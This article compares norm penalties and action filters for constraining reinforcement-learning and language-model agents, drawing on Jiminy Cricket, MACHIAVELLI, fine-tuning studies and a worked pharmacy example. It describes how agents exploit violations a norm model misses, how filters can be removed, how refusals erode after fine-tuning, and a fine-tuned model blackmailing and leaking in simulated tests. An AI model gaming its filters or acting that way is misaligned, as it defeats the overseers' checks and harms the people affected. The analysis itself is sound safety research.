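| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
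| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On average, the norm model rated annoying teammates almost as highly as helping them, and rated walking south lower than shooting the robbers. Because its ratings were so noisy, the differences between agents may partly reflect how well each formula tolerates rating errors.

The measure of good behavior is loose as well. In Playground World and Clerk World, Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if the shortest solution didn't need it and it didn't make the task fail. Taken literally, this definition includes looking around the room and even annoying a teammate. The loose definition might explain why the positive-reward agent scored 40% in Playground World, where its formula apparently gave it no reason to help anyone.

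Superhero World used a more direct measure, the balance between peaceful and violent actions. The experiment's clearest result is that the reward agents outperformed the filter on this measure. But each agent trained only five times per world, and the researchers didn't test the shaped agent without its norm model.

### Twenty-five games, two judges

Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison in Jiminy Cricket by giving the same underlying agent either a penalty or a filter, both based on the same norm model. They ran each method on all 25 games from five starting points, the last of which was 80% of the way through an expert's solution. Each run lasted 15,000 training steps, and they averaged the results over the last 50 episodes.

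The norm model was weak here too, answering only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions correctly. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, replacing the model's judgments with the labels in the games' source code, which were treated as always correct. The immorality score adds up immoral actions against others, each weighted by severity from 1 to 3.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
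|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, learned norm model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter, learned norm model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Filter, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The filter produced better behavior than the penalty with both judges, and none of the agents lost much progress. With the learned norm model, the advantage was small. The filtered agent had the better (lower) score in 18 games and the penalized agent in 7, and two games, Moonmist and Suspect, account for 44% of the average difference. With the perfect judge, the filter did better in 24 of 25 games, by a wide margin in most.

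The quality of the norm judgments affected behavior more than whether they were used as a penalty or a filter. A penalty based on perfect judgments led to less immorality than a filter based on learned ones (1.26 against 1.90). Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a filter with a different norm model, which estimates how pleasant a situation is. That agent scored 2.44, worse than the agent penalized by the original norm model. A designer with limited time might gain more from improving the classifier than from switching between a penalty and a filter.

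The filter with the learned norm model reduced immorality by 39% according to the paper's table, from 3.13 to 1.90, but the paper's text gives the reduction as 64%. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the difference by the lower value instead of the higher one, since 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. The text makes the same error with a change from 0.054 to 0.040, which it reports as a 34% reduction when the correct figure is about 26%. The text also reports that the filter lowered immorality in 23 games, but the table supports 22.

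### A penalty of 0.5 against a deduction of 10

The two methods in Jiminy Cricket differed greatly in strength, with a penalty of only 0.5 against a deduction of 10. Because the agents choose with a softmax, the effect of each is easy to work out. Suppose that a flagged command and a harmless one are otherwise worth the same. After the agent has learned the penalty perfectly, the flagged command is worth 0.5 less, and the agent chooses it with probability

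$$\frac{e^{-0.5}}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.38$$

An agent that would choose the flagged command half the time without the penalty chooses it about once in 22,000 times with a deduction of 10. If the command also earns a point in the game, the agent is still better off using it when the penalty is 0.5.

With a perfect judge, the penalized agents did better than this calculation suggests, reducing immorality by 60%. They may have learned to avoid places where they would incur several penalties. Still, the experiment compares a small penalty with a near-ban on immoral actions. Hendrycks and colleagues report results for only one size of penalty, so we don't know how a penalty of 10 would have done. It might have closed the gap or made the agents so cautious that they stopped making progress.

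The penalized agent also has to learn which commands carry a penalty in each new scene, either by experience or by guessing from similar scenes. The filter judges each command before the agent has ever tried it. With only 15,000 training steps per run, this difference probably favored the filter, particularly when its verdicts were perfect. The filter also works from the start, and the filtered agents took fewer immoral actions than the unfiltered ones throughout training.

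#### With the filter on

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the filter on during both training and evaluation, so the score of 0.13 measures the policy and the filter together. The penalized agents had no norm model at decision time, so their scores measure only the policy. The comparison is fair for an operator who will always keep the filter on, but it doesn't show how a policy trained with the filter would behave without it.

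The deduction changes the action values from which the agent chooses, but the paper doesn't specify whether it also enters the learning target, the sum towards which each update moves the old estimate. What that policy learned depends on this detail. If the target used the plain values, the pharmacy agent would walk past the queue, as if the operator had added the filter after training. If it used the values after the deduction, entering the back room would be worth 0 and the agent would queue. The filtered agents in Jiminy Cricket completed almost as much of the games as the others, so whichever version was used can't have lowered completion much. However, the agents completed less than 4% of the games, so they rarely carried out the long plans that would reveal a difference.

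#### Aimless harm

The low completion rates also limit the experiment. An agent with random action values scored 2.75 for immorality, not far below the 3.13 of the trained agent without a norm model, so most of the harm in these games was probably aimless rather than a way to earn points. The agents also earned most of their points early in an episode but kept acting immorally at a nearly constant rate.

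It is easier to stop an agent from kicking a bystander for no reason than from taking a wallet it needs. The experts' solutions averaged an immorality score of 14.12, because finishing the games involves many more of these acts. An agent able to get that far would be a much harder test of both the penalty and the filter.

### A repeat with five runs each

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Jiminy Cricket in 2022, running each experiment five times. They started with an agent whose command generator had already learned from Delphi to propose fewer harmful actions. They added either a penalty or a filter, both based on the same smaller version of Delphi.

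Ammanabrolu and colleagues first checked the games' labels by showing 210 labeled situations to crowdworkers. The workers agreed with the label on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the whole label, which also covers severity and who is affected, only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore ignored severity, so their harm scores aren't directly comparable with the immorality scores above.

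| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-trained generator alone | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| With a filter | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| With a penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| With a filter and a perfect judge | 0.45 | 3.52% |

The filter beat the penalty again, and this time the agent trained with the penalty also made more than a third less progress than with the generator alone. But neither improved on the generator alone. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that pursuing the task and the norm together makes learning harder and training noisier. Another possible reason is that the generator had already learned most of what it could from this norm model. The perfect judge still reduced harm considerably, so there was room for improvement.

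Results for individual games were unstable. In Moonmist, which contributed most to the filter's lead in the original experiment, the penalized agent now caused about half as much harm as the filtered one. The average across many games is therefore better evidence than any single game, though the filtered agent caused less harm in only 16 of the 25 games.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also reran the original agents. The filter reduced harm by 37%, from 2.35 to 1.48, which supports the 39% in the original paper's table rather than the 64% in its text. When they trained the command generator on more data, without teaching it any norms, harm with the same filter rose to 2.16. They suspect that the extra data made the generator propose more harmful commands. A filter's score therefore depends on the agent it is used with, and can change when developers improve a part of the agent unrelated to norms.

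### From game players to language model agents

None of these experiments involved a language model that planned its own actions, although some used one to suggest commands. The 2025 comparison by Mujtaba and colleagues again filtered small reinforcement learning agents and used prompted language models only as a baseline. Tennant and colleagues trained language models, as did Singh, but they varied only the reward and did not test filtered agents.

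There are reasons to expect different results with language model agents. They usually write their actions instead of picking from a short list, so a filter can't rank every option in advance. The nearest equivalent is the rule from Road Runner, which blocks a bad proposal and makes the agent try again. A pretrained model may also need fewer examples to learn what a penalty is for, which would reduce the filter's early advantage. A more capable agent will also find more violations that increase its reward. In Jiminy Cricket, a penalty of 0.5 mostly had to discourage harm that gained the agent nothing, but an agent that could finish the games would often gain points by causing harm and accepting the penalty.

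## What is left when the norm model is removed or replaced?

Agents usually change after deployment. An operator may switch off the norm model to save money, replace it with one that has different norms, pair a newer policy with the same norm model, or train the existing policy on new tasks. A setup that works well after one of these changes can work poorly after another.

The table shows the outcome of the pharmacy errand after three of these changes, with no retraining. The filter is a hard mask that always blocks the theft, all action values start at 0 before training, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. In the last row, the agent trains with a penalty of 5 and gets the mask afterwards.

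| Arrangement | The norm model is switched off | A new norm model allows taking medicine in an emergency, and one occurs | A new policy, trained on the task reward alone, takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only, λ = 5 | Queues | Queues | Steals |
| Filter only after deployment | Steals | Takes the medicine | Leaves with nothing |
| Filter throughout | Queues | Queues | Leaves with nothing |
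| Penalty plus filter | Queues | Queues | Leaves with nothing |

### Switching the norm model off

After the norm model is removed, the agent trained only with a penalty still queues, because it never used the model when choosing actions. The agent whose filter was added after training steals on its first errand without the filter.

The agent trained under the mask also queues, but it has not learned to avoid theft. If a delivery takes it into the back room, it is as ready to take the medicine as to leave.

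In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) measured what remains of a penalty's effect in Craftax, a survival game with a much larger world, where the agent gathers resources and earns reward for achievements. One of their rules forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows and snails, which are easy food. The agent can still eat by growing plants.

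During training, a hand-written detector subtracted 10 from the reward whenever the agent killed such a creature. The researchers then ran the trained agents in a version of the game where the detector counted kills but didn't affect the reward.

| Training | Average return | Episodes with at least one kill |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.1 | 95% |
| Penalty at a tenth of its weight | 35.3 | 76% |
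| Full penalty | 31.8 | 1% |

With the full penalty, the policy almost never killed, but its return was about 5 points lower. The weak penalty failed, much as one would expect from the errand. Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill is worth about 2.5 points to the agent, so the agent loses less by taking a small enough penalty than by going without the food.

The study also compared how the remaining kills were spread across episodes for agents with similar returns. The agent with the weak penalty killed more than once in 13.8% of episodes. An agent whose penalty was adjusted to limit the average number of kills did so in 1.3%. A third agent, which lost nearly all credit for its return once an episode contained more than one kill, did so in 0.4%. An operator who switches off a norm model and then checks only the average number of kills could therefore miss a few very bad episodes.

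These results come from one game with three training runs per setting. The detector follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't make the errors a trained classifier would. Singh and colleagues didn't train agents under a filter, which they say leaves the safety "in the machinery rather than the agent".

### Giving the agent different norms

Suppose the operator installs a norm model that allows stealing medicine in an emergency, and the model's description of the scene includes whether there is an emergency. A filter applies the new verdict at once. The penalized policy needs retraining because the old verdicts are already part of its action values. Until then, it still assigns theft a value of 5 in an emergency, so it queues.

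However, a filter's verdicts can change faster than the agent's plans. The agent that trained under the old mask is now allowed to take the medicine, but it still values the back room at 0 and never goes there. Only the agent that trained without a norm model benefits immediately, because it already valued the theft at 10 and only the filter stopped it.

Stricter norms are easier to introduce than looser ones. If the new norm model forbids buying this medicine without a prescription, it flags "queue and pay", and every agent with a filter stops buying it that day. The agent trained with only a penalty keeps buying it until someone retrains it. A filter can therefore enforce a new prohibition on any agent, but a new permission helps only an agent that has already learned the value of the permitted action.

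Retraining for each new norm can take a lot of computation. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes fine-tuning the same 12-billion-parameter language model five times, each time with rewards from a classifier for a different moral value. The researchers then trained another model to combine the five models' answers according to a given moral profile. This makes it easier to change the balance among the five values, but adding a sixth would presumably require another training run.

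Mujtaba and colleagues present their filter as a way to avoid this drawback. They trained fifteen classifiers, one for each kind of harm or power-seeking, and an operator can choose which to use while the agent is running. Each classifier also has a setting for whether the agent should do less or more of what the classifier detects.

Installing a new norm this way still requires a classifier that recognizes violations of it. The classifier for unfair treatment has a recall of 66.7%, and its reported scores imply that only about one in 75 of the actions it flags is really unfair. The classifier for physical harm is much better, with a recall of 96.3% and most of its flags correct or nearly so. An operator can switch between the two quickly, but the unfair-treatment classifier would be much less useful.

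### A new policy under the old norm model

Developers often replace the policy and keep the rest of the system. This removes any norm the old policy learned from a penalty, but a filter carries over to the new policy, as the Pong blocker of Saunders and colleagues did.

The new pharmacy agent has never trained under the filter, so it leaves the back room with nothing, even if its predecessor had learned to queue. The developers have to train each new policy under the filter so that it can complete the errand.

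A deduction that was large enough for the old policy may also be too small for the new one, for example if the developers have rescaled its rewards.

### Adding a filter to finished agents

Mujtaba and colleagues ran the largest test of a filter on agents trained without it. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). In its 134 text games, the player picks from a list of actions at each step, and violations such as killing and deception are labeled. Mujtaba and colleagues chose the ten of the benchmark's 30 test games that best covered the violations, and trained one agent per game for 50,000 steps on game reward alone. They then added the classifiers, which had been trained on other games in the benchmark.

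For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues trained a second agent for each game with the "artificial conscience" of Pan and colleagues. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, describe this conscience as a language model trained on everyday moral judgments. It scores each available action, and a worse score lowers the reward the agent expects from that action. The version that Mujtaba and colleagues used also scores power-seeking and harm to others' well-being.

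In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that random play scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on game reward alone | 29.67 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.65 | 106 | 106 |
| Equal mixture of agent and classifier (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier in full control (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
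| Random play | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their filter produces more ethical behavior than training with the conscience. Their violation scores support this, but the difference is small and the loss of game points is large. With the conscience, the violation score fell by 56 to 106, and the game score fell from 30 to 28. With the equal mixture, the violation score fell by 62 to 100, and the game score fell from 30 to 16. Choosing the mixture over the conscience would therefore lower the violation score by another 6 points and the game score by another 12, more than two fifths of the 28 points the agent earned with the conscience.

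Random play also scores 100 for violations, and it earns only 3.6 points fewer than the equal mixture. With the classifier in full control, the agent earns no more than random play, as expected, because the classifiers contain no information about how to win. Some games also require a violation to progress or to unlock an achievement, so any agent that avoids violations loses some points in those games.

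The filter's totals are averages across several agents, each steered away from one kind of violation or power-seeking, whereas the conscience-trained agent had to avoid all of them at once. This difference matters most for the scores on individual violations. With the classifier in full control, killing falls to 50 and deception to 65, compared with 102 and 98 for the conscience-trained agent, but those two lower scores come from different filtered agents. An operator who wanted both reductions would have to combine the classifiers, which would dilute their influence on each action.

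The researchers also steered agents away from two violations at once, using an equal mixture. These agents averaged 97 for total violations and 14.1 game points.

With only ten games, a few unusual ones can also dominate the averages. The unfiltered agent's trespassing score averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 325 across games. The reductions in trespassing, stealing and spying were not statistically significant, though most other reductions were.

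#### Was the conscience still on?

This comparison could show how much of a norm remains in a policy, but only if the researchers switched off the conscience before measuring the agent's behavior. Mujtaba and colleagues call the conscience a training-time method and say its deductions bias the action values during training, but they don't specify whether the deductions continued during the scored runs.

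Swoboda and Lauwaert describe the conscience as scoring every action before the agent chooses, which is consistent with a filter that stays on but doesn't prove that it does either. In the earlier Jiminy Cricket experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues left their version of the conscience on while measuring.

If the conscience was off, the policy alone had learned enough to reduce violations from 162 to 106 while losing few points. If the conscience was on, these numbers measure the policy and filter together, and the policy alone might have committed anywhere up to 162 violations, or even more.

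Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that an agent with an artificial conscience embodies moral values, because the conscience ranks the available actions and steers the agent's choice. They treat the conscience as part of the agent. If an operator can remove it and leave a working agent that kills and steals, then the values belong to the policy and conscience together, not to the policy alone.

### Pushing the same agents the other way

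Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed their classifiers so that the filter favored violations. They applied the reversed filter to the agents trained on game reward alone and to those trained with the conscience. They wanted to show that an operator can undo earlier alignment, for example if it enforced the wrong norms. The table shows total violations.

| Weight on the classifier (α) | Plain agent, steered to fewer | Plain agent, steered to more | Conscience agent, steered to fewer | Conscience agent, steered to more |
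|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 162 | 106 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 106.0 | 107.8 | 104.0 | 107.7 |
| 0.4 | 101.8 | 109.3 | 103.0 | 110.8 |
| 0.6 | 99.0 | 109.8 | 99.5 | 109.9 |
| 0.8 | 96.4 | 109.8 | 96.4 | 110.6 |

For the plain agent, even a filter that favored violations reduced them from 162 to about 108, almost as much as a filter that discouraged them. Most of the improvement in the main comparison therefore can't be due to the classifiers' moral judgments.

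Randomness is one likely cause. The mixture draws actions from probabilities, so if the unfiltered agent always took its highest-valued action, adding the filter would make its play more random whichever way the classifier steered it. Random play scores 100 for violations. Randomness could also free an agent from a loop of repeating the same violation. A weight of 0.2 reduced points from 29.67 to about 19 in both directions, which fits this explanation. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that reverse steering had little effect on the plain agent because it was already committing so many violations, but this doesn't explain why the total fell.

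The difference in scores between steering away from violations and steering towards them is a better measure of what the classifiers contribute. At a weight of 0.8, this difference is 13 points for total violations, but it is much larger for some of the individual violations the researchers targeted. Deception scored 71 when they steered the plain agent away from it and 159 when they steered towards it. For unfair treatment, the scores were 103 and 102, so its weak classifier made almost no difference.

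#### What the reversal says about the policy

Reverse steering pushed the conscience-trained agents back towards violations. At a weight of 0.8, their deception score rose from 98 to 162 and their killing score from 102 to 163, about as high as in agents that never had a conscience. Total violations rose only from 106 to 111, while points fell from 27.65 to 14.6.

It would be easy to conclude that the conscience had taught the policy nothing. But a strong enough push would produce violations in any agent, including one that had fully internalized the norm. Suppose a pharmacy agent never steals of its own accord, even in the back room. The operator adds a reversed norm model that gives theft a probability of 0.95, with a weight of 0.8. The chance of theft is then

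$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

The agent steals on three visits out of four, although its policy hasn't changed. The experiment measures how far the added layer can override the policy, and at this setting the policy gets only a fifth of the weight in the agent's decisions.

Smaller weights should reveal more about the policy. At 0.2, the policy makes up four fifths of the weighting, yet the plain and conscience-trained agents had nearly the same total violations in both directions. This might mean that training with the conscience had little lasting effect on the policy, though the plain agent's score had also fallen almost to the level of random play, which left hardly any difference to detect. A filter-off test would be more informative if the researchers also switched off the conscience's deductions and had both agents choose actions in the same way.

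### Training the policy further

A policy can also lose a norm while it learns something else. Suppose the developers of the pharmacy agent with a penalty of 5 resume its training on the task reward alone. The agent queues, so at first it gets no new information about theft. Eventually, random exploration takes it into the back room, where theft is still its preferred action, and it earns the full 10 without a penalty.

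If each learning update moves an estimate halfway to its target, the norm lasts for two such visits. The first raises the value of theft from 5 to 7.5. The second moves the value of entering halfway from 5 to 7.5, to 6.25. This is more than the 6 that queueing is worth, so from then on the agent goes straight to the back room.

A larger penalty delays this. With a penalty of 12, the agent starts with a value of −2 for theft and prefers to leave the back room, so it learns that the penalty is gone only after it tries the theft at random. It then needs three more visits before it prefers the back room to the queue. An agent that trained under a mask and continues without it also needs four visits in total if it tries the theft on the first.

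Keeping a hard mask on during the new training prevents the agent from being rewarded for theft. The agent won't steal while the mask remains, whatever else it learns.

#### Ordinary tasks can wear norms down

In the errand, the agent forgets the norm because it learns that stealing earns more reward. Neural networks can also lose a norm by learning something unrelated. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Saunders and colleagues suspected it in Pong.

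Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, took language models that had already been through their developers' safety training and trained them further on harmless examples of agents using websites or writing code. They gave each model harmful tasks before and after the extra training and recorded how many it completed and how many it refused.

| Model | Type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
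|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

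Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training, but part of the increase comes from greater skill. Before training, Llama completed only 2.4% of harmless web tasks, so it would have failed at many harmful ones even without refusing. Refusals are better evidence about the norm. They fell in all five models trained on code, though only slightly in GPT-4o-mini. On the web tasks, they fell sharply in Llama and rose in the other two models, which had rarely refused before training.

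These models learned to refuse through ordinary safety training rather than a norm penalty on actions, but both methods store the norm in the policy's parameters, where later training can change it.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. After training on artificial records of tool use, the model leaked information and blackmailed people more often in simulated tests. Filtering the training records didn't meaningfully reduce this. Neither the original model nor the trained ones showed any scheming in other tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

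### Traces that later training leaves behind

A pharmacy agent that stores its action values in a table would keep no trace of its old penalty once the value of theft returned to 10. In language models, however, behavior can return to its original state before the parameters do.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that learned a behavior and then had it trained out of them. Even when they scored the same as the original model on that behavior, they gave the examples from the first round of training a higher probability than the original model did. The difference generally grew with the length of the first round, and models trained longer in that round also relearned the behavior faster. Failing a test with the filter off therefore doesn't prove that the penalty left nothing in an agent's parameters. Such a trace doesn't make the agent behave well now, but it may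 reduce the training needed to restore the behavior.

Hahm and colleagues looked for a simple way to restore refusals at decision time. Before the extra training, every refusal Llama gave on harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". When they made the trained model start each answer with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks in their test. The model may still have recognized these tasks as harmful, or it may simply have finished the sentence it was forced to begin. Its success on harmless web tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3%. On code tasks, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%. The researchers then used an automatic search to find openings that increased refusals considerably and reduced performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%.

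Developers who still have the original parameters can also restore some of them. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that copying back a small part of the parameters recovers lost alignment. The method undoes some of the copying if the model gets worse at its new task.

Researchers disagree about how easily trained norms wear off. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity. A language model learns from far more text in its initial training than in its alignment training, and the theory predicts that further training tends to pull it back towards what it learned initially. The pull is stronger when alignment has moved the model further, so a more thoroughly aligned model can revert faster.

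*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a case where this didn't happen. The researchers had influenced the models' alignment during initial training through training texts about AI. They then trained the models on about 1.9 million harmless conversations, some 728 million tokens, and the models' misalignment stayed at roughly the same level. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, since the alignment was already part of the initial training. It does suggest that when a model learns a norm affects how long the norm lasts. A norm penalty usually comes late, when the agent learns its task.

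Harmful behavior can persist in the same way. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that had learned harmful behavior from a narrow set of images. After further training on harmless data, the misalignment score of its answer to a test question fell from 95 to 55, but the answer was still judgmental and stereotyped. This is a single answer, so it doesn't show how common such persistence is.

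### Who can take the filter off

Anyone who runs a policy's weights, the parameters learned in training, can run them without a filter. In the mixture that Mujtaba and colleagues use, setting α to 0 restores the original agent exactly. This takes no data, training or technical skill. If a developer publishes the weights of an agent that steals, along with a filter to stop the stealing, each person who downloads the weights can decide whether to use the filter. The openings that Hahm and colleagues add to a model's answers are just as easy to leave out.

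A penalized policy has no filter to switch off. Someone who wants it to steal has to train it further or add something that overrides it, like the reversed classifiers. Neither is very difficult. The harmless training in the Llama experiment unintentionally weakened refusals, and someone trying to remove them could choose more effective examples.

When a company runs the agent on its own computers, customers can't remove a filter that the company applies to every action. But some companies let customers train a model further without giving them the weights, and this training can weaken norms stored in the policy. Hahm and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash on code, even though the developers keep both models' weights private. Gemini then refused only 3% of harmful coding tasks, down from 20%. That training would not have changed a separate filter run by the company, although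 the filter would have had more harmful actions to catch.

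## Which choice puts optimization pressure on the norm model?

Every norm model misses some violations. A missed violation matters more if the agent commits it often, and an agent that searches for reward may commit it far more often than chance. Optimization pressure is the degree to which this search favors actions that the norm model wrongly passes. Training on a norm penalty can create a lot of this pressure. Filtering the actions of a fixed policy creates much less, unless the agent always picks the most valuable action that the filter allows.

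### Borrowing the medicine

Suppose again that the norm model flags "take the medicine" but passes "borrow the medicine". The agent never brings the medicine back, so borrowing has the same effect as taking it and earns the same reward of 10.

Suppose also that the agent's training on the task reward stopped early. In the back room, it takes the medicine with probability 0.89, borrows it with probability 0.01 and leaves with probability 0.10. If the operator now adds a hard mask, the agent borrows with probability 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09, and leaves with probability 0.91. The mask makes borrowing about nine times as likely, but it raises the probability of leaving by the same factor. The pharmacy now loses its medicine on about 9 visits in 100, down from 90.

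The operator could instead train the agent further with a norm penalty of 12. In the back room, taking the medicine is then worth −2, leaving is worth 0 and borrowing is worth 10, so the best policy there is always to borrow. The back room becomes the best route again, as it does under a mask with the same gap. Without the option to borrow, a penalty of 12 was enough to keep the agent honest even if it started in the back room, but it is not enough once the norm model misses a single violation.

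The agent gets there gradually. A policy-gradient update changes each action's raw score in proportion to $\pi(a)\,(Q(a)-V)$, where $V$ is the average value of the current policy, here −1.68.

| Action in the back room | Probability | Value with the penalty | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.89 | −2 | −0.28 |
| Borrow | 0.01 | 10 | +0.12 |
| Leave | 0.10 | 0 | +0.17 |

At first, the score for leaving rises more than the score for borrowing because the agent leaves ten times as often. A designer who checked the agent at this stage would conclude that the penalty was working. But as the agent takes the medicine less often, the agent's average value rises above 0, which makes leaving worse than average. From then on, each update lowers the score for leaving and raises the score for borrowing, until the agent borrows almost every time.

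### How far a mask can move a policy

The difference between the two methods holds well beyond the pharmacy. Researchers often measure how far a new policy $\pi'$ has moved from an old one $\pi$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \pi'(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one averages, over the actions the new policy chooses, the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart.

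Let $Z$ be the share of the old policy's probability that passes the norm model. A mask divides the probability of every passing action by $Z$, so the ratio inside the logarithm is always $1/Z$, and

$$D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{a\text{ passes}} \pi'(a)\,\ln\frac{1}{Z} = -\ln Z$$

In a single decision, the mask moves the policy by 0.11 nats if 90% of the agent's probability passes and by 2.3 nats if only 10% passes. In the back room, where 11% passes, it moves the policy by 2.2 nats. Ten decisions in a row with a 90% pass rate add up to about 1.05 nats.

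This is also the smallest change that removes every flagged action. For any other policy $\rho$ that avoids them,

$$D(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = D(\rho\,\|\,\pi') - \ln Z$$

and the first term on the right can't be negative. An operator can estimate $Z$ for a given agent by letting the agent propose actions and counting how many the filter passes.

Training has no such limit. A policy that always borrows is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6 nats, from the original one. If the agent had started by borrowing once in a million visits, training could still have made borrowing almost certain, a move of 13.8 nats, while a mask with the same pass rate would have raised borrowing only to about nine in a million.

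The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Training raises the odds of borrowing rather than leaving because borrowing gets more reward, while a mask keeps those odds at one to ten regardless of the reward for borrowing.

### Putting a limit on training

Developers can limit how far training moves a policy. A common way is to subtract $\beta$ times the KL from the expected reward, so that the agent pays for every nat. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, recount, the best policy then has a simple form:

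$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, the original policy, on evidence from the reward. If the reward were only a very large norm penalty, the formula would reduce to the hard mask, so the penalty alone doesn't favor borrowing over leaving. The task reward pushes the agent towards the miss, and in ordinary training the agent learns from the task reward and the penalty together.

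The table applies the formula to the back room with a penalty of 12.

| Cost per nat, β | Take | Borrow | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 17% | 78% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.05% |

With $\beta=5$, the limit keeps borrowing down to 10%, about the same as under the mask, but it also keeps the agent close to its old habit of taking the medicine. With $\beta=2$, taking becomes much rarer and borrowing replaces it. No value of $\beta$ in this example does as well as the mask, because the limit restrains the drop in taking that the designer wants as well as the unwanted rise in borrowing.

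### When a filter selects the misses

The result for masks assumes that the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. Many agents instead take the highest-valued action that the mask allows. Suppose such an agent has learned that borrowing, which the norm model wrongly allows, is worth 10. Once the mask blocks taking, the agent will borrow on every visit without any retraining.

The problem grows with the number of options. Suppose an agent can break a norm in ten ways, each worth more to it than any harmless action. The norm model misses 10% of violations, close to the average for the classifiers of Mujtaba and colleagues. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is

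$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The agent therefore breaks the norm in 65% of such situations, even though the norm model detects 90% of violations. With 50 options, the figure is 99.5%.

Real errors are probably not independent. Ten descriptions of one theft are similar, so the norm model may flag all of them or none. If it always flagged all or none, the chance that at least one gets through would stay at 10%. The true figure for a given agent lies between 10% and the figure for independent errors, and recall measured on separate examples doesn't determine it.

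Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied this kind of selection in language models. Their system draws $N$ answers to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer that scores highest under a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

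In the simplest case, some unsafe answers pass the filter and outscore every safe one. If these make up 1% of the answers the model produces, the chance of returning an unsafe answer after sampling $N$ answers is at least $1-0.99^N$. This bound is about 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. Improving the filter delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the filter lets through half as many of these unsafe answers, the system reaches the same chance of failure after sampling about twice as many answers.

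More generally, the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe answers get the highest scores among those that pass the filter. If very high scores are more common among the unsafe ones, the probability of returning an unsafe answer can approach 1 as $N$ grows, even when the filter and the reward model both have very small average errors.

In a toy problem, the filter correctly rejects 60% of candidates, and one in forty of those it passes is unsafe. The reward model's errors vary much more for unsafe candidates, so it occasionally overrates one by a wide margin. Picking the top-scoring passing candidate returned an unsafe one 2.3% of the time with one sample and 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the passing candidates, which amounts to a hard mask on the original probabilities, kept the unsafe rate near its one-sample level.

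#### With real models

The effect was smaller in language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 714 safety benchmark prompts. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and used a separate classifier to determine whether the returned answers were actually unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% to 13.4% as $N$ rose from 1 to 256.

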